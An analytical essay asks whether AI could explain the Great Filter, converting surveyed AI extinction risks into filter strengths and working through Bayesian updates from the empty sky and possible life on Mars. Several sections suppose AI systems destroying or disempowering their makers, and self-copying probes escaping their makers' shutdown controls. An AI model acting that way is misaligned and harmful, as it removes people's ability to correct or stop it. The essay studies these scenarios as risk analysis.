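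One commenter on Lewis's essay suggested that the machines might expand too fast for anyone to see them coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, they would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind their own light. Another commenter replied that if this were common, the machines would have taken most planets long ago, so most civilisations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do. Faster expansion also wouldn't make the machines rarer. In the model of fast, loud civilisations, the whole filter still has a strength of at least 13. If every civilisation at our stage ended in a fast-expanding AI, the future filter would be zero and the past steps would have to account for the filter's full strength.

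### Machines that fail after their makers

An AI might be able to kill everyone without being able to run an industrial economy. In *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter*, an online discussion of Lewis's point, one participant thinks many possible AIs could cause extinction but not colonise the universe. A participant in another discussion, *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, speculates that an AI could copy its makers' skills well enough to destroy them but still make things up in unfamiliar situations, until one of these errors destroyed it too. *The Gaia Filter* describes AI agents with no drive to preserve themselves, in a world where some people sincerely want to protect nature from civilisation. It says this idea predicts a silent sky, but any disaster that kills everyone and leaves nothing behind would also produce one.

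The usual answer is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, so a capable AI would go out and collect it. There could be exceptions, such as an AI that only wanted to stimulate its own reward signal and so might have little use for other stars. But this argument doesn't require every AI to expand. If nine in ten broke down or lost interest, the remaining tenth would limit this part of the filter to about one order of magnitude.

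The reply is more plausible for early AI, which depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that killed its makers at that stage would soon stop working. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev guesses that machines that can maintain and extend an industry in space with little human help are 50 to 200 years away. For AI to be a strong filter in this way, nearly every civilisation would have to die before its machines reached that point.

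### Collapse with no successor

AI could also help cause a war or an epidemic that left no working machines. This avoids Lewis's objection, but Hanson argues in *Two Types of Future Filters* that such a disaster would usually be a delay rather than a filter. He expects Earth to stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years and doubts that any very hard step has occurred in the past half billion. Even if most animals and plants died, complex cells and sex would probably survive, and evolution could produce something like humans again.

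How much repeated attempts weaken the filter depends on how dangerous each attempt is. Suppose a new civilisation takes half a billion years to evolve, so that Earth gets four attempts including ours. If each has a 50% chance of destroying itself, at least one will probably survive, and the filter's strength falls from 0.3 to 0.03. If each has a 99% chance, the strength falls only from 2 to 1.4. Four attempts can reduce the strength by at most 0.6 orders of magnitude, however deadly the danger is. Faster recovery would help more, since thirty attempts could reduce it by about 1.5. So Hanson's argument rules out ordinary disasters as a strong filter, but not a danger that destroys nearly every civilisation. The argument would also fail if human intelligence was a very hard step, because a second attempt might then never come.

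The trap's reliability is harder to explain. Garrett expects regulation of AI to be very difficult, perhaps impossible, and thinks all technical civilisations will probably misjudge how profoundly AI will change them. His reasons come from human politics, such as rivalry between nations and a research community too scattered to supervise. A civilisation with one government, or one that developed AI slowly, might avoid the worst of this. Among 50 million civilisations, even very unusual kinds would occur many times.

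### Machines that stay at home

AI might stop a civilisation from expanding through space without killing anyone. In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed that civilisations become too complex for their members to manage and hand more of their major decisions to AI. According to Ivliev, Popov thinks a rational AI would see little point in spreading across the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance.

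A good argument against expansion could be a more consistent filter than war, because sufficiently rational AIs might all accept it. Wars depend on local accidents, so some civilisations should escape them.

Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on what one wants. An AI with no interest in empires might still want backups in case disaster struck its home system, and they would be cheap. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Near Earth, roughly that much sunlight falls on a square kilometre of space in nine hours. (Launching the probe and stopping it at the other end would take more.) He argues that backups are worth sending if

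p × V > c

where p is the chance of a disaster that would end a civilisation living in one place, V is the value it puts on its survival, and c is the cost of the backups.

The formula leaves out the possibility that the backups become a threat. Hanson suggests that a government ruling a single star system might fear that distant colonists would escape its control and eventually overpower it. It might then forbid expansion for as long as life survived. He finds it hard to imagine such a ban lasting, but worries about it roughly as much as about disasters that a stronger government could have prevented. A government run by AI might keep to its policy longer than a human one.

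Even so, the same policy would have to prevail almost everywhere and last for millions or billions of years. Popov's proposal could produce a strong filter only if nearly all AIs, though built by different species for different purposes, ended up with goals that gave them no reason to leave, and nobody has shown that they would.

### Machines too quiet to see

Ivliev expects machines to expand, but in ways that are hard to detect. They would send small probes that hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and use little of what they find. In his example, a civilisation launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach every star within 100 light years. If each probe then builds two or three more from local materials, there could be a million to a billion of them within a few million years. Surveys for the waste heat of whole galaxies would not detect them.

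Yet Ivliev doesn't think quiet expansion fully explains the silence. Old probes should have arrived in the Solar System by now, and since nobody has found one, he concludes that civilisations able to send them probably never arose within reach of us. In his account, the main filter still comes before machines can expand on their own.

That conclusion seems premature, because the search for artefacts has hardly begun. Ellery proposes a more specific test, based on the idea that a self-copying probe might use the Moon as a factory and build nuclear reactors there from local materials. The reactors would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium isotopes, which future lunar missions could look for.

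The larger difficulty is Ivliev's assumption that the makers limit how often the probes copy themselves and can always shut them down. If one group among a billion probes escaped those controls and began to enclose stars, the expansion would no longer be quiet.

### Which AI outcomes count

Since the Great Filter covers whatever prevents visible expansion, an outcome can add to it without any loss of life.

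| What AI does | What it adds to the future filter |
|---|---|
| Replaces its makers and expands visibly | Nothing |
| Destroys its makers, then fails or stays at home | Something, but little if even a few such AIs expand |
| Helps to cause a collapse that leaves no machines | Something, minus the effect of later attempts on the same planet |
| Persuades or forces a civilisation never to expand | Something, if the policy lasts |
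| Spreads too quietly to see | Something, even if its makers thrive |

The first row removes the link between a silent sky and the danger of AI. Lewis argues that the more of the filter someone thinks is ahead of us, the less they should fear an AI that kills its makers and expands, because many civilisations would have reached our stage without producing one. Katja Grace similarly concludes in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that under the self-indication assumption, which favours a late filter, AI deserves less concern relative to other existential threats than it otherwise would.

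*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the empty sky as somewhat reassuring, because either we are unusual or technological progress levels off before AI can do anything visible from another star. But the first possibility is not reassuring. Lewis gives the example of a universe in which a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving AI. The sky would be silent because almost nobody had built AI, and anyone who did would still face a 90% chance of disaster.

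## Estimates of AI risk on the same scale as evolutionary steps

Many researchers and forecasters have given numerical estimates of the danger that AI poses to humanity. We can convert these to filter strengths and compare them with the estimates for the thumb and the origin of life. But they apply to humanity, not to civilisations in general, and the people who made them usually don't say whether the machines would go on to expand.

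### What researchers and forecasters expect

Katja Grace, who used the self-indication assumption to argue for a late filter, also led one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, which ran in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025. One question asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years.

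*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions). They estimated the chance that a catastrophe linked to AI would, within five years, kill more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The table gives the experts' median answers.

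| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This outcome is much less severe than extinction, but it also excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

People who work on existential risk tend to give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in that field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their median was 25%, half of them answered between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a self-selected audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the researchers' question, and the median answer fell in the 40–60%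 band. Both events probably attracted people who were already worried.

Individuals' estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

It is hard to tell whether these estimates have risen. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The 2026 panel's 10% is not directly comparable, because it refers to a catastrophe that could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive and assumes rapid progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favour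 slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which shows unease but does not measure the risk.

How a survey frames its questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey's framing. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers did not show researchers to be fixated on extinction. That is compatible with a median of 5%, since someone can take a 5% risk seriously and still worry more about a more immediate one.

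Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models were probably trained on the same published estimates.

### Converting the risks

If a share d of civilisations fails at some stage, the chance of passing is 1 − d and the strength is −log₁₀(1 − d). The table applies this formula to several of the estimates, treating each as the share of all civilisations that AI stops. One of them, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development goes ahead at full speed.

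| Risk | Strength | Who gives this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.002 | Median superforecaster, 2022 (extinction by 2100) |
| 5% | 0.02 | Median AI researcher, 2023 |
| 10% | 0.05 | Median expert, 2026 (rapid progress, by 2100) |
| 25% | 0.12 | Median summit attendee, 2026 (any cause) |
| 50% | 0.3 | Middle of the Harvard audience's median band |
| 75% | 0.6 | AI Futures Project (full speed) |
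| 90% | 1 | |
| 99% | 2 | |
| 99.9% | 3 | Yampolskiy |

The strict count of opposable digits, with three origins outside our ancestry, gave a strength of 0.004. With only one independent origin, it was 0.1. The median researcher's and the median 2026 expert's estimates of AI risk fall between these two figures, so on this reading AI contributes about as little to the filter as the thumb does. The origin of life could contribute between zero and nearly 50 orders of magnitude, and the whole filter on the path to a loud civilisation is at least about 13 orders of magnitude. A 99% AI risk would account for only 2 of those 13. To account for all 13, AI would have to stop all but one civilisation in ten trillion.

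The conversion exaggerates AI's contribution to the Great Filter in some cases. The survivors of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might still settle space, and an AI that replaced its makers and expanded into space would add nothing to the filter.

But a danger can be severe and still add little to the filter. A 50% chance of extinction would be by far the worst threat humanity has faced, yet it would add only 0.3 orders of magnitude. The scale measures how well a danger explains why we see no signs of other civilisations among a billion trillion stars, and halving the number of civilisations would explain almost none of that.

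### One civilisation in ten, or one chance in ten

Suppose a restaurant tells you that its soup carries a 10% risk of food poisoning. This could mean that one diner in ten reacts badly to an ingredient, or that there is a one in ten chance the whole pot has gone off and will make everyone who eats it ill. Your own risk is the same either way, but a full dining room of healthy people would rule out only the second possibility.

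A 10% risk from AI has the same ambiguity. It could be a frequency, meaning that AI destroys one civilisation in ten, or a credence, meaning that we are 10% confident that AI destroys nearly all of them. The next table compares the two for a billion civilisations at our stage, assuming that survivors expand visibly and that civilisations destroyed by AI leave nothing behind that could do so.

| | AI destroys one civilisation in ten | 10% credence that AI destroys nearly all, 90% that it destroys none |
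|---|---|---|
| Risk for humanity | 10% | 10% |
| Survivors out of a billion | About 900 million | All of them, or almost none |
| Chance of a silent sky | Practically zero | Up to 10% |
| Filter strength | 0.05 | Either 0 or at least about 9 |

Only the second kind of risk could be the Great Filter. Bostrom likewise argues that for any existential risk to be the Great Filter, it must plausibly destroy "virtually all" sufficiently advanced civilisations, not just have a significant chance of destroying humanity. Asteroids and supervolcanoes fail this test, so he thinks a more likely candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

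A person's estimate of AI risk for humanity may combine risks that vary between civilisations with risks that all civilisations share. Rivalry between companies or a careless government could ruin one civilisation and spare another, so uncertainty about these is mostly about how often they ruin civilisations. Whether anyone can control a machine much cleverer than its makers may have the same answer everywhere. If so, someone who gives a 10% chance that control is impossible is giving a 10% chance that no civilisation can achieve it. None of the surveys described here separates the two kinds of risk, so we can't infer the probability of a nearly universal AI filter from their medians.

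### What the silent sky adds

The silence can raise someone's estimate of the probability of a universal danger. As a toy calculation, suppose they give a 5% chance to a strong future filter, meaning that almost every civilisation at our stage fails without leaving anything that expands. They also give some chance that the past filter is strong enough to explain the silence on its own, and they treat the two as independent. The silence then rules out the possibility that neither filter is strong.

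Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the numbers are as follows.

| Where the strong filter lies | Strong past filter has a 50% prior | Strong past filter has a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Both past and future | 25 | 5 |
| Future only | 25 | 45 |
| Past only | 475 | 95 |
| Neither (ruled out by the silence) | 475 | 855 |
| Worlds left | 525 | 145 |
| Of these, with a strong future filter | 50, or 9.5% | 50, or 34% |

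The same 50 worlds have a strong future filter in both columns. What changes is how many others survive. If F is the prior for a strong future filter and P the prior for a strong past one, the general formula is

probability after seeing the silence = F / (F + (1 − F) × P)

The silence multiplies the odds of a strong future filter by 1/P, where P is the probability of a strong past filter. Someone who is 90% sure of a strong past filter should therefore raise the 5% estimate for a strong future filter only to about 5.5%.

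The calculation assumes that a world without a strong filter would never look silent. If we had a 50% chance of failing to notice expanding civilisations, the 34% would drop to about 9%. The calculation also leaves out any evidence from our own existence. Applying the self-indication assumption would favour weak past filters and make the update far larger, at least if simulated observers don't count.

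The 5% also doesn't include every way AI could be disastrous. If the same person gives a 20% chance that AI replaces its makers and then expands, 75% is left for civilisations that survive AI and expand. The silence affects the probability of each outcome differently.

| What usually happens after our stage | Before | After, with a 50% prior for a strong past filter | After, with a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
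| Civilisations fail and leave silence | 5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| AI replaces its makers and expands | 20% | 19% | 14% |
| Civilisations survive and expand | 75% | 71% | 52% |

Something expands in the last two rows, so only a strong past filter can explain the silence in those cases. The odds between those rows stay at 4 to 15 throughout, and their percentages fall only because the first row has grown. Outcomes in which AI expands therefore drop out of the update, and evidence about how likely they are has to come from the study of AI itself.

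Ignoring this distinction can badly inflate the estimate. Treating the whole 25% danger in the first two rows as a silent future filter, and using the 10% prior, would give 77%. The correct total for the two rows is 48%, but only if the 5% was a sensible starting point. Surveys don't support that 5% or any other particular value.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

The two columns of the toy calculation can also represent one person's estimates before and after a discovery. Suppose most of the 50% prior for a strong past filter comes from the possibility that life hardly ever begins, and that the later steps alone have a 10% chance of being a strong filter. If a probe then finds life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth, it is no longer credible that life hardly ever begins. The prior for a strong past filter falls from 50% to 10%, and the probability of a strong future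 filter rises from 9.5% to 34%.

This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's hope that Mars is sterile. Finding life there would remove the most comfortable explanation for why we see no alien civilizations, though it would not make the future any more dangerous than it already was. Hanson made the same point in 1998, when he called evidence of extraterrestrials "likely bad (though valuable) news". *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* quotes this remark.

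If finding a fossil vertebrate reduced the chance of a strong past filter to only 1%, the probability of a strong future filter would rise to 84%. Bostrom calls such a find "a crushing blow".

Finding no life on Mars would be good news, but it would change the estimate much less. Even if life begins easily, it might have missed Mars or left no trace. If we would have an even chance of finding life there when it begins easily, finding none would lower the estimate only from 9.5% to about 7.5%.

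The discovery on Mars would have mixed implications for AI risk. In the example with expanding machines, it raises the probability of a silent failure from 9.5% to 34% but lowers the probability of replacement by an expanding AI from 19% to 14%. The silent failure need not involve AI, because the update applies to the whole future filter, which could consist of AI, another technology or something nobody has thought of.

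Bostrom's argument depends on past and future steps being roughly independent. Verendel and Häggström tested this by splitting p, the chance that a suitable planet reaches our level, into r, the chance that it produces simple life, and s, the chance that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours. As before, q is the chance of then becoming visible across the universe. They treated the silence as failure on all N planets, each with a chance r × s × q of success, and then added the discovery of simple life on one planet.

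| Starting belief about r, s and q | Effect of finding simple life on the expected value of q |
|---|---|
| Independent, each uniform from 0 to 1 | Falls |
| Independent, each log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 | Falls |
| All three equal, log-uniform over the same range | Rises |

In the last row, a universe is either friendly to complexity at every stage or hostile at every stage. Finding life on another planet would then suggest that our universe is friendly and that our own prospects are better. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme to be a very good choice, but they show that the reversal still holds when the prior gives a little weight to every other combination.

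A weaker correlation is possible, but it is hard to see what would cause it. The chemistry that joins nucleotides into RNA seems to have little to do with whether a civilisation can control its machines. For AI, at least, independence looks like the better approximation, so Bostrom is probably right about the direction of the effect, though its size depends on the priors.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* raises another objection, that the Great Filter depends on a hard-steps model that may be wrong. But the toy calculation does not require hard steps, because a strong past filter could also consist of steps that a planet gets only one chance to pass. If every past step turned out to be easy, the silence would need another explanation, and a strong future filter would become more likely.

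### How each estimate could be checked

The filter strengths for thumbs, life and AI look alike on paper, but people arrive at them in very different ways.

| Estimate | What people base it on | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposable thumb | A count of independent origins | New fossils and better family trees |
| Origin of life | Early dates, RNA chemistry and a prior | A second origin, or RNA that sustains itself in realistic conditions |
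| Whole filter | Searches of stars and galaxies | Wider searches, including for artefacts |
| AI risk | Judgement about an event with no precedent | Nearer forecasts, tests of AI systems and, eventually, the outcome |

An estimate for the thumb starts from events that happened several times. There is no such count for AI, because we know of only one civilisation and its outcome is still undecided. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures such as the "more than 10%" from Anthropic's researcher sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats them as measurements, but it applies to estimates of much of the filter too. The upper limit on how long life might take to begin is also a judgement, and it can change the filter's estimated strength by tens of orders of magnitude.

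Forecasters can build a record on shorter-term questions. However, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, become less accurate as the time horizon lengthens, so a good record on elections does not establish skill at predicting extinction. The record on AI is also mixed. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but one did so in 2025. An error about the pace of AI need not mean an equal error about its danger, but the expert panel's median estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

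The two sides still disagree after debating each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither side materially changed the other's views. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, in which the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. These probabilities correspond to filter strengths of 0.1 and 0.0005, so if both groups mean their probabilities as frequencies, a disagreement that matters greatly for policy hardly affects the filter.

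Some of the new panel's forecasts will be easier to score. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and about a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. It would test whether people understand how AI systems fail, but many small accidents would not show whether a rare one could end civilisation.

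Forecasts of human extinction are hard to test against the outcome, because nobody would be left to record that one had come true. If people are still here in 2100, they can only look back as survivors, so their survival will fit a 1% risk and a 50% risk almost equally well. The same observation selection effect complicates estimates of the past evolutionary steps. A loss of control to AI that left people alive would be easier to observe.

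People can also change the risk from AI, unlike the probability of life originating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI developers, starting from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In the model, a rule that applies to all developers reduces the chance to 5.8%, and the corresponding filter strength falls from 0.6 to 0.03. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the rule reduces it to 3.8%.
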